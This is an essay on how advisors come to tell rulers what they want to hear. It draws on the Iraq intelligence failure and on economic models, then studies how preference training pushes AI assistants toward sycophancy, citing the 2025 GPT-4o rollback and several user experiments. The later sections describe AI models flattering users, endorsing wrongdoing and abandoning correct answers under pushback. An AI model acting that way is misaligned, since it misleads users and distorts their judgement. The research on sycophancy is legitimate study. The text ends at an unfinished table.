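On 24 September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, including a claim that Iraq could use some of them within 45 minutes of an order. Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative", although his staff knew about the gaps in it. Rovner quotes one staff member, Daniel Pruce, who suggested issuing the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that assesses intelligence for the government. Pruce also wanted to put more emphasis on the fact that the dossier's unsupported assertions came from intelligence. Blair's staff were using their advisors' authority to persuade the public, which gave them a reason to prefer advice without caveats.

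Two British inquiries reached conclusions much like the American ones. Lord Butler's review in July 2004 found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier made the intelligence seem fuller and firmer than it was. Butler also criticized the government for printing the 45-minute claim without explaining what kind of weapons it referred to. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in July 2016, found that Blair had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify, but found no evidence that his office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

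Critics often cite a British memorandum from July 2002 as proof that the administration manipulated intelligence. In it, the head of MI6 reports after talks in Washington that the Americans were fixing the intelligence and facts around the policy. Wald notes that the memorandum does not specify who had said what to whom. It is good evidence of how a well-placed ally saw the administration, but it does not show that any analyst changed an assessment.

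### Which explanation fits which evidence

A shared prior belief that Iraq had the weapons explains the most. Analysts, officials and several foreign intelligence services all started with it. An analyst who sincerely reports that belief is not conforming, even if the ruler is delighted to hear it. The shared belief explains why analysts trusted Curveball and suspected the tubes. It also explains why they resisted claims of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where they had no such belief. It doesn't explain the missing caveats, because someone who is 90% sure of something can still write "we judge".

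The CIA's handling of the tubes is the clearest example of selective scrutiny. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency refused in early September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. In January 2003, tests by its contractors suggested that the tubes were too weak to spin fast enough. The CIA questioned the method, and the contractors supplied a correction that supported the agency's view.

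People treat unwelcome evidence this way in the experiments on motivated reasoning, and the analysts may have done so without thinking of Bush. Cheng and Reshidi's incentive is different because it requires advisors to expect that the principal will check unwelcome reports more closely. The repeated questions about al-Qaeda look like such checking, but the analysts did not change their judgment on that subject. Nobody has shown that officials questioned cautious assessments of Iraq's weapons more than alarming ones.

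Career incentives fit how managers at the CIA's weapons centre behaved, and may help explain the missing caveats and the Energy Department's vote. The best evidence comes from after the invasion. In late 2003, an analyst who had investigated Curveball in Iraq told the centre's managers that Curveball was a fabricator. The office director accused the analyst of "making waves" and being "biased". The analyst later had to leave the centre, as did a colleague who wanted to reassess the chemical weapons. The CIA did not recall Curveball's reports until May 2004. A former analyst said managers had worried about how changing position would look to their superiors and the White House.

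But the centre may not have been unusual. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of its analysts said that managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% of all CIA analysts.

Some career incentives had nothing to do with what Bush wanted. The retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom, whom the Carnegie Endowment quotes, argued that Israeli analysts also overestimated Iraq because they feared blame for missing a threat. Analysts are praised when a bleak forecast comes true, and people are too relieved to complain when it doesn't. American analysts had similar reasons to fear missing a threat after 1991 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. This incentive would lead analysts to exaggerate threats even under a president who wanted peace. In 2002 it pushed in the same direction as Bush's wishes, so the case can't show how much each contributed.

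There is less evidence that fear of punishment silenced American analysts before the war. The State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force all put dissents in writing, and Miscik was willing to lose her job.

CIA analysts thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, and therefore evidence of a nuclear programme, partly because Iraq had demanded more exact measurements than a rocket seemed to need. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that the engineers worked for a rigid and demanding boss who wanted quick results. The lead production engineer tightened the specifications because he was afraid of being blamed for rejected parts. Other engineers asked for tight specifications to look as if they were solving the rocket's problems.

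## Ways of getting candid advice, and their limits

Rivalry between advisors is one of the oldest remedies for conformity, and economists have worked out when it should help. It can still fail, as it did when American agencies argued for more than a year about Iraq's aluminium tubes and the president received the wrong answer.

### Advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that a ruler who wants both sides of a question investigated may do better to hire two partisans than one neutral investigator.

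Suppose a ruler could expand a port, close it or leave it alone. One search might produce strong evidence for expansion, and another for closure. Each takes a month and has a 40% chance of success. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the ruler leaves the port alone. The ruler can't see how hard anyone searches, so pay can depend only on the decision.

A single investigator should get a bonus only if the ruler changes something, because a bonus for leaving the port alone would reward idleness. One month-long search leads to a change 40% of the time. A second search raises this only to 48%, because its finding may cancel out the first. To make the second search worthwhile for the investigator, the bonus has to equal 12.5 months' wages, so the ruler pays an average of 6 months' wages for 2 months' work. If searches succeeded more than half the time, the second would make a change less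 likely, and no bonus would be large enough.

Now suppose the ruler hires an advocate for each side and pays a bonus only to the winner. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of winning, and one who doesn't search has no chance. A bonus of about 4.2 months' wages is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the ruler pays 2 months' wages on average. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans are also cheaper when their pay can depend on the information they provide.

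The ruler has to be able to promise these payments in advance. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out this assumption in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* and drop it from their own model. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) also show that when advisors have to give something up to disclose evidence, adding another advisor can make the others disclose less and leave the ruler worse off.

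Above all, the ruler has to recognize strong evidence. The Energy Department was a well-informed opponent of the CIA's theory about the tubes, but most readers of the estimate could not tell which agency had the better case. (Researchers have proposed similar contests between AI systems, which a later section covers.)

### Advisors who disagree with the ruler

An advisor may work hard without any bonus if he thinks the ruler is mistaken. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an advisor who wants the same thing as the ruler but has a different prior. Suppose both want a lockdown of the right length, which the ruler expects to be 40 days and the advisor expects to be 60. Each prior has a standard deviation of 20 days. The advisor can look for evidence as precise as the priors, so after seeing it, each would settle halfway between their own prior and the evidence.

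The advisor expects the evidence to point to 60 days, which would move the ruler to 50. If losses grow with the square of the error, the evidence is worth 200 to an advisor who already agrees with the ruler, because it reduces uncertainty, and 500 to the one who disagrees, because he also expects it to correct the ruler's mistake.

The same advisor will sometimes hide what he finds. If the evidence points to 30 days, the ruler would choose 35, while the advisor would now prefer 45. By claiming to have found nothing, the advisor can keep the ruler nearer to 40. A ruler who understands this will suspect that an advisor who reports nothing may be hiding evidence for a shorter lockdown, and will choose a somewhat shorter one. This gives the advisor another reason to search, because he needs evidence to show.

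An advisor who disagrees with the ruler therefore gathers more evidence but discloses less of it. Che and Kartik prove that a small difference of opinion is better than none, because it causes very little hiding. They do not find the same benefit from a small difference in aims. An advisor who simply prefers long lockdowns has no reason to expect the evidence to change the ruler's mind. Che and Kartik also find that a ruler should not hand the decision to an advisor who disagrees, since someone who can act on his own opinion has less need to prove it.

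Their evidence from real institutions is slight. They report that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more justices dissent, which fits the idea that disagreement makes people work harder. But difficult cases could produce both long opinions and dissents.

The model also assumes that the ruler can interpret the evidence he sees. If he doubts the advisor's competence, he may blame a surprising finding on poor work. An advisor with very different views will foresee this and make less effort. Che and Kartik therefore expect rulers who know less about their advisors' competence to choose advisors whose views are closer to their own, which leaves the remedy weakest for the rulers who most need it.

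### Rivals who copy one another

Rival advisors are also less useful if each waits to hear what the others say. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who care about their reputations may ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments.

In a simple case from Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011), a project is equally likely to succeed or fail. Half of all advisors are smart, with evidence that is right 80% of the time, and the other half have worthless evidence. Nobody, including the advisors, knows who is smart. Two smart advisors always see the same evidence because they are looking at the same facts. The first advisor has predicted failure, but the second has evidence of success. The table shows how likely it will seem that the second advisor is smart once the result is known, assuming everyone expects honest reports.

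| Second advisor predicts | Project succeeds | Project fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Failure | 46% | 65% | 56% |

The second advisor now thinks success and failure are equally likely, so copying the first is a much better choice, because an advisor who is wrong alone looks far worse than one who makes the same mistake as a colleague. Judging both advisors by the result doesn't prevent this copying, because how they compare with each other still affects their reputations.

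*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) shows that copying of this kind usually doesn't depend on smart people tending to make the same mistakes. It is a comment on a paper by Scharfstein and Stein, who thought that it did. Once the first report has shifted everyone's expectations, the next advisor is in much the same position as one who faces a confident ruler. In a long enough line of advisors, copying is certain to start eventually, even if their evidence is independent.

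A ruler can prevent advisors from copying the first speaker by collecting their written reports before they hear one another. The czar would have done better to use his rival ministries this way than to let them reply to each other at length. But advisors who report separately can still repeat what everyone believed at the start.

### Assigned dissent

A ruler can make it an advisor's job to object. From 1587 to 1983, the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. An advisor in this role can criticize the ruler's plan without seeming incompetent or disloyal, because everyone knows that objecting is part of the job.

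A devil's advocate objects to good and bad plans alike, just as Goldman's disciple agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. The ruler therefore learns nothing from the fact that the advocate objects. The objections can help only if the ruler is willing and able to assess their content.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether assigned dissent affects people's thinking in the same way as sincere dissent does. She describes the experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much to award in a personal injury case. The participants all favoured less than $150,000. Unknown to them, the researchers had written the other members' messages in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a much larger award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter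 had supposedly asked for a devil's advocate, using identical arguments in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Facing a devil's advocate seems to have made them surer of that position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate helps a group more when the group knows that the advocate believes the arguments. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. Those with a sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to hold the assigned view. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone who is playing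 a part, since they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

These experiments measured thoughts and proposals, not whether decisions were correct. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) comes closer to what a ruler needs. Its 135 groups worked on a hiring problem that members could solve only by combining what each of them knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever solved it, while groups that began with real disagreement did better, even if nobody had started with the right answer.

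Assigned dissent may still be useful where people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing choice if their members started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may make it easier for people in such a group to voice doubts they already have.

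### Israel's review unit

Israel has made it a permanent practice to assign people to dissent. Before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence was confident that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. Days before the attack, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the south, wrote reports saying that Egypt's military exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on.

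After the war, military intelligence set up a small review department to challenge its own assessments. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote in 2007 that the unit employed experienced officers whom other analysts respected. Its papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision makers, so no middle manager could withhold them as Siman-Tov's superior had withheld his.

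Hamas still took Israel by surprise on 7 October 2023. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the review unit had warned in the preceding weeks that a clash with Hamas was becoming more likely. That is much weaker than predicting an invasion, and press accounts after a disaster may make earlier warnings seem clearer than they were.

Even a good review unit is easy to ignore, because most of its warnings are false. Suppose a surprise attack happens in one month out of 300, and the unit issues a warning in 60% of the months with an attack and 10% of the months without one. After a warning, the chance of an attack is still only about 2%. That may justify putting troops on alert, but it won't persuade a prime minister that the other analysts are wrong.

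Sincere dissent has also failed. According to a November 2023 report in *The New York Times*, an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that July that a Hamas exercise closely matched an invasion plan Israel had obtained. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The analyst's objection was real evidence because nobody had assigned the analyst to disagree, but the colonel relied on the belief it contradicted when judging it.

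### Hiding the ruler's view

Rulers can also make it harder for advisors to agree with them by keeping their own opinions private. In Prendergast's model, for example, a worker conforms only after getting some idea of the boss's opinion.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's advisors spent several days discussing how to respond to the Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. His brother Robert writes in the memoir *Thirteen Days* that the president stayed away from some of the meetings so as not to inhibit the discussion. "Personalities change when the President is present", he observes. Opinion moved from an air strike towards a naval blockade, which Kennedy chose.

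The case is less clear than the memoir suggests. Recordings show that on the first day, Kennedy told his advisors that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles. They therefore knew his first opinion, yet most of them moved away from it. He was also keeping to his public schedule so that reporters would not suspect a crisis, and his brother was in the room to hear what everyone said. His absence may have helped, but we can't tell from one case how the discussion would have gone if he had stayed.

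Keeping the ruler's opinion secret works best when advisors don't already know it. In 2002, everyone in Washington knew what Bush thought of Saddam Hussein. Secrecy also doesn't stop advisors from conforming to other people's opinions. If they have to guess what the ruler thinks, the safest guess is often whatever most people think.

### Secure jobs and analytic standards

An advisor whose job is secure has less to fear from telling the truth. Wald notes that the US director of national intelligence serves at the president's pleasure, unlike the director of the FBI, who has a fixed term. But a fixed term is weak protection if the ruler can still end it early. FBI directors have ten-year terms, and Donald Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his.

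Superiors can protect analysts where the law doesn't. In 2005, senators heard allegations that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, had tried to get analysts moved because they would not support his claims about Cuban and Syrian weapons. Wald writes that the analysts' superiors refused to retaliate against them, and that Colin Powell reportedly visited the analysts to reassure them. She rejects the Bush administration's view that an official crosses the line only by forcing analysts to change a conclusion. She argues that under this test, whether an official has crossed the line depends on how much pressure the analyst can endure.

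Wald proposes a log of every contact officials have with analysts who are writing a report, and an ombudsman to examine transfers and resignations. She also wants analysts to require stronger evidence for a finding that is likely to lead to war, as courts do for a criminal conviction. This would have made the Iraq estimate more cautious, but it also makes analysts more likely to miss a real threat.

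Tenure may also weaken the incentive to work hard, as Prendergast's flat salary does. And it can't make a ruler listen, so an official who can't be fired may still distort a report to keep the ruler's trust, as Morris's analyst does.

After Iraq, the United States also tried to require good analytical practice. The 2004 law that created the post of Director of National Intelligence required someone in the director's office to hear analysts' complaints about politicization. Wald reports that by July 2005, each agency had to state its confidence in any of its sources that an estimate relied on. She thinks such a rule might have exposed how little the CIA knew about Curveball. A 2007 directive, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysis to be independent of politics, to separate evidence from assumptions and to consider alternatives. A later version assigns probability ranges to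 words, so that "likely" means a 55–80% chance. Under these rules, a cautious analyst can defend a caveat as a requirement.

Some evidence suggests that the reforms changed what analysts were willing to write. In a November 2007 estimate, the agencies concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, which undercut the Bush administration's warnings. The estimate also explained its confidence levels and how it differed from an earlier one. But analysts who had just been badly wrong about Iraq might have been more careful even without new rules.

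In January 2021, the intelligence ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate that officials had politicized intelligence on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He also found that some analysts had been reluctant to share their work on China because they disliked Trump's policies. Zulauf criticized both officials and analysts, but his report came two months after the election.

Since 2025, the rules have protected written advice better than the officials responsible for it. The National Intelligence Council kept its conclusion about Venezuela, but its two leaders lost their posts. On his first day back in office, Trump also signed an order to make it easier to dismiss career officials who influence policy.

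Officials have used analytic standards to criticize earlier assessments. In July 2025, the CIA published a review, ordered by its director, John Ratcliffe, that found faults in how intelligence agencies had concluded that Vladimir Putin wanted Trump to win in 2016. In February 2026, the CIA withdrew or revised 19 older reports that it said fell short of its standards for impartiality. Some of the criticisms may be fair, but if a ruler's appointees decide which work is biased, analysts may find it safest to write what those appointees will accept.

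### Paying advisors to predict one another

Scoring rules work only when there is an outcome to compare the advice with. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed comparing it with another advisor's report instead, a method they called *peer prediction*.

Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 10% chance that a dam is unsafe. Two engineers each run a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The ruler might pay them for agreeing. But an engineer whose test shows a problem thinks there is only a 31% chance that the dam is unsafe, and a 38% chance that the other test shows a problem too. Since the colleague will probably say "safe", the engineer is more likely to be paid for saying "safe" too.

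Peer prediction removes this incentive by converting each report into a forecast of the colleague's report. If an engineer says "unsafe", the ruler records a 38% chance that the colleague will also say "unsafe". If the engineer says "safe", the ruler records 22%, the chance that the colleague's test shows a problem when the engineer's own test doesn't. The ruler then gives each forecast a Brier score and pays more for lower scores.

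An engineer whose test shows a problem believes the 38% figure. If the colleague is honest, saying "unsafe" gives an expected score of about 0.47, and saying "safe" gives 0.53. Honesty is therefore the better choice, even though the engineer expects the colleague to disagree. The ruler's opinion of the report does not affect the score.

The difficulty is that each engineer's best report depends on what the other does. Suppose both always say "safe", whatever their tests show. The ruler then scores a 22% forecast of "unsafe" against a report of "safe", which gives a penalty of about 0.09. An engineer who said "unsafe" instead would receive a penalty of about 0.30, so neither has a reason to change. Repeating what everyone believed beforehand is therefore an equilibrium too, and the engineers do better in it than by being honest, which would bring an average penalty of about 0.37.

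Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (2014) had people play repeated games in which each player's payment depended on how their report compared with other players' reports. Players tended to settle on uninformative reports. When players received a fixed payment instead, most told the truth.

Later methods stop rewarding this kind of agreement by comparing answers across many questions. In Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh's version, the ruler pays two engineers based on how often they agree about the same dam, minus how often their reports on different dams agree. Two engineers who always say "safe" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. Honest engineers agree about 68% of the time on the same dam and 62% on different ones, so they earn a little. But they could earn more by agreeing to call every old dam unsafe. Also, a ruler deciding whether to go to war does not have dozens of similar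 wars to compare.

### What the ruler must still be able to judge

All of these remedies leave the ruler with something to judge, though it isn't always the subject itself.

| Remedy | What the ruler must still judge |
|---|---|
| Advocates | Which side has the stronger evidence |
| An advisor who disagrees | What the evidence means, and whether a surprising finding is a mistake |
| Assigned dissent | Whether the objections are good ones |
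| Hiding the ruler's view | How much to trust each report |
| Secure jobs | Whom to appoint in the first place |
| Analytic standards | Whether a report breaks the rules or is merely unwelcome |
| Peer prediction | How accurate advisors are in general, and whether they are colluding |

Peer prediction requires the least understanding of any particular report, but the ruler needs fairly exact figures to set the payments. Rulers can hide their own opinions and collect reports separately with little effort and no expertise, so they have little reason not to do both. These steps help keep the advisors' evidence intact, but the ruler still has to decide how much weight to give it. They would also have done little about the belief that American analysts shared before the Iraq war, because most of the analysts would have written the same thing working separately.

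## How AI assistants are trained towards agreement

AI assistants such as ChatGPT have no careers to protect, but their developers reward them for pleasing a judge, much as Prendergast's boss rewards a worker whose output nobody can measure. An assistant starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its developer then uses *preference training*, which teaches the model to produce answers that human or automated judges rate highly. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people do the judging.

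In the usual version, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a judge picks the better one. From many such verdicts, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer a score. The scores have to fit the verdicts through the formula

chance that a judge prefers A to B = 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

The developer then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the way it wrote before. If a request had only two possible answers, the best adjustment would multiply the odds of giving answer A by

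exp((score of A − score of B)/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty.

Training can greatly amplify a slight preference for agreement among judges. Suppose two answers are equally good in other respects, and judges choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.2 higher. An assistant that agreed half the time before this training would then agree 55% of the time if β were 1, but 88% if β were 0.1.

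Each step has a counterpart at the court of a ruler who rewards advice on sight.

| Preference training | A ruler's court |
|---|---|
| A judge compares two answers, often without learning which was right | The ruler hears two reports and favours one immediately |
| A reward model predicts the judge's verdicts | Courtiers work out what the ruler likes |
| The developer makes high-scoring answers more common | Advisors who please the ruler rise, and others imitate them |

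Users often state their opinion when they ask an assistant a question, which gives it something to agree with. Prendergast's worker conforms because he expects a reward, but training makes an assistant give agreeable answers more often whether or not it has expectations or anything like a motive. Most researchers therefore use "sycophancy" to describe a pattern in an AI model's answers and take no position on its motives.

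Developers also reward things other than agreement. They can check whether some answers, such as solutions to maths problems, are correct, and this feedback does not reward the assistant for repeating a user's mistake.

### Early evidence

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked language models questions in prompts where the user first described their own views. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that matched the user's views. Models without any preference training did this about as much as models with it, so preference training can't be the only source of sycophancy. Models may also learn it from conversations on the internet, where people often talk to others who share their opinions.

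Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which features of an answer lead human judges to prefer it. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They described each pair by 23 features and estimated how much each affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer a judge preferred.

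Other things being equal, judges also preferred truthful answers. That preference conflicts with the preference for agreement only when the user is mistaken, which is also when the advisors in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model do the most harm by conforming.

This evidence shows that judges reward agreement, but not how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from their verdicts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most studies of the question are observational. These studies can't separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the method used to adjust the assistant.

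### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users can press thumbs-up as soon as they have read an answer, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

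OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The company released the update on the basis of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call".

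The user trial was a poor check because its ratings, preferences and usage data measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the answers were accurate. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but it was vague and unquantified.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials go well. Neither account describes an experiment that tested the changes separately, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed by itself.

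### Preference data, automated judges and user profiles

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used the same measure to examine three possible sources of sycophancy. They counted agreement as inappropriate only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification.

In three datasets of human judgments, people tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, though the size of that preference varied. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of about 11 percentage points. The gap was 9 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and under 2 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right. But when users made false claims about moral or personal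 matters, it was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's judges slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple story that people teach AI models to flatter them. The results show that the choice of judges and questions matters. They are weaker evidence that human verdicts do little harm, because a small preference can grow in training, as in the 55% example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the human verdicts, so they could not measure this growth.

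Developers often replace human judges with an AI model that follows written criteria, and the researchers trained models this way. Criteria that sound kind can reward agreement. When the researchers asked Claude to write criteria for "social harmony", for example, it wrote that judges should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers chose 20 such values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each one, they trained one copy of a small model with criteria that emphasized the value and another with criteria that emphasized its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, and the second 36.9%. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training, but it is small given that the researchers had picked the values to produce it. When they picked values at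 random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

Telling a trained model about the user had the largest effect. Many assistants store a profile of each user and add it to new requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented person, followed by a message written to draw agreement on something that person might believe. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

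Prendergast's worker needs some idea of the boss's opinion in order to agree with it. A profile gives the assistant a similar idea of the user's opinion, even if the user has said nothing about the subject. Users' manner also affected how often the models agreed. Without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. Machiavelli's advice to show that the truth does not offend you may therefore work on chatbots too.

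### What agreement does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how 11 AI models and people answered questions about how to behave. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

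They then registered their hypotheses before running three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes and read an answer that endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot.

Participants who read endorsing answers to the imagined disputes rated themselves 43–62% more in the right than those who read critical ones, and were 21–28% less willing to apologize or make amends. After the live chats, the differences were 25% and 10%. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that an answer came from an AI made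 them trust it less, but did not reduce its influence.

Developers who train on users' ratings therefore have a reason to keep sycophancy. The harm is harder to establish. The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no group that received no advice, so the criticism may have caused part of the difference. The claim that sycophancy distorted people's judgement is also weaker for the live chats, where nobody knew who had been in the wrong, than for the imagined disputes, where other people had at least given a verdict.

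Repeated use of sycophantic AI may also make interacting with people feel harder and less satisfying. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants that found this effect over time.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a puzzle with a known answer, which avoids the difficulty of deciding who is right. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how confident they were, and a chatbot then showed them another example. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two".

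An assistant can mislead people with examples that are all true. Suppose the numbers go up to 20, and a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 90% chance that it is "any even numbers". The narrow rule allows 8 three-number sequences and the broad one allows 1,000. If the user believes that the assistant picks at random from the sequences the rule allows, seeing 8, 10, 12 multiplies the odds of the narrow rule over the broad one by 125, and the user's confidence in the narrow rule rises from 10% to 93%. But if the assistant picked 8, 10, 12 because it fitted the user's guess, the example is no evidence for the narrow rule.

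The table shows how often participants found the rule and how much their confidence changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% | not given here |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
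| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, a version of GPT-5.1, did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Random examples helped more than deliberate contradiction, though more people dropped out when the examples were random. This fits the earlier evidence that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for independent information. Preference training may not be the cause of the ordinary chatbot's confirming examples, because it may have treated the guess as a request to illustrate it.

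### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the fear that sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or give to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding or decided alone.

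The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it reduced the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth, from about one standard deviation without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

The chatbot not only brought people's views closer together but also made them somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot mentions. Gentzkow and Shapiro's ruler discounts agreement in the same way.

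But when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap barely narrowed. A ruler with such an advisor would be about as divided from his opponents as if he had consulted nobody.

The two groups of researchers also disagree about what users want. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite preference, but they compared endorsement with criticism. Both results could be right if people dislike criticism and also dislike more flattery than they are used to. The topics differed too, and a correction about an investment is easier to accept than one about how you treated a friend.

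### How sycophantic are current models?

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate 24 kinds of behaviour. While 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the experts disagreed a great deal about which behaviours qualify. They most readily applied the word to a model that gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and were much less sure about deferential language and a reluctance to criticize.

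A model's sycophancy ranking can depend on what the benchmark measures. SycEval, which tests how models respond when users dispute facts, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures how far models validate users and accept their framing of a problem, ranked it as the least.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a view, the answer moves towards it, and the move makes the answer less faithful to evidence or good reasoning. This is close to the definition of conformity used for human advisors, and it excludes ordinary politeness and sympathy. But someone still has to decide what a good answer would have been, which is difficult for most of the personal questions Cheng and colleagues studied.

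The test is clearer for false factual claims. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a stubborn user who argued for a mistaken belief for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, when they detect metal. A second set of questions relied on stereotypes. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's belief as true.

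| Model | False claims, 5 turns | False claims, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
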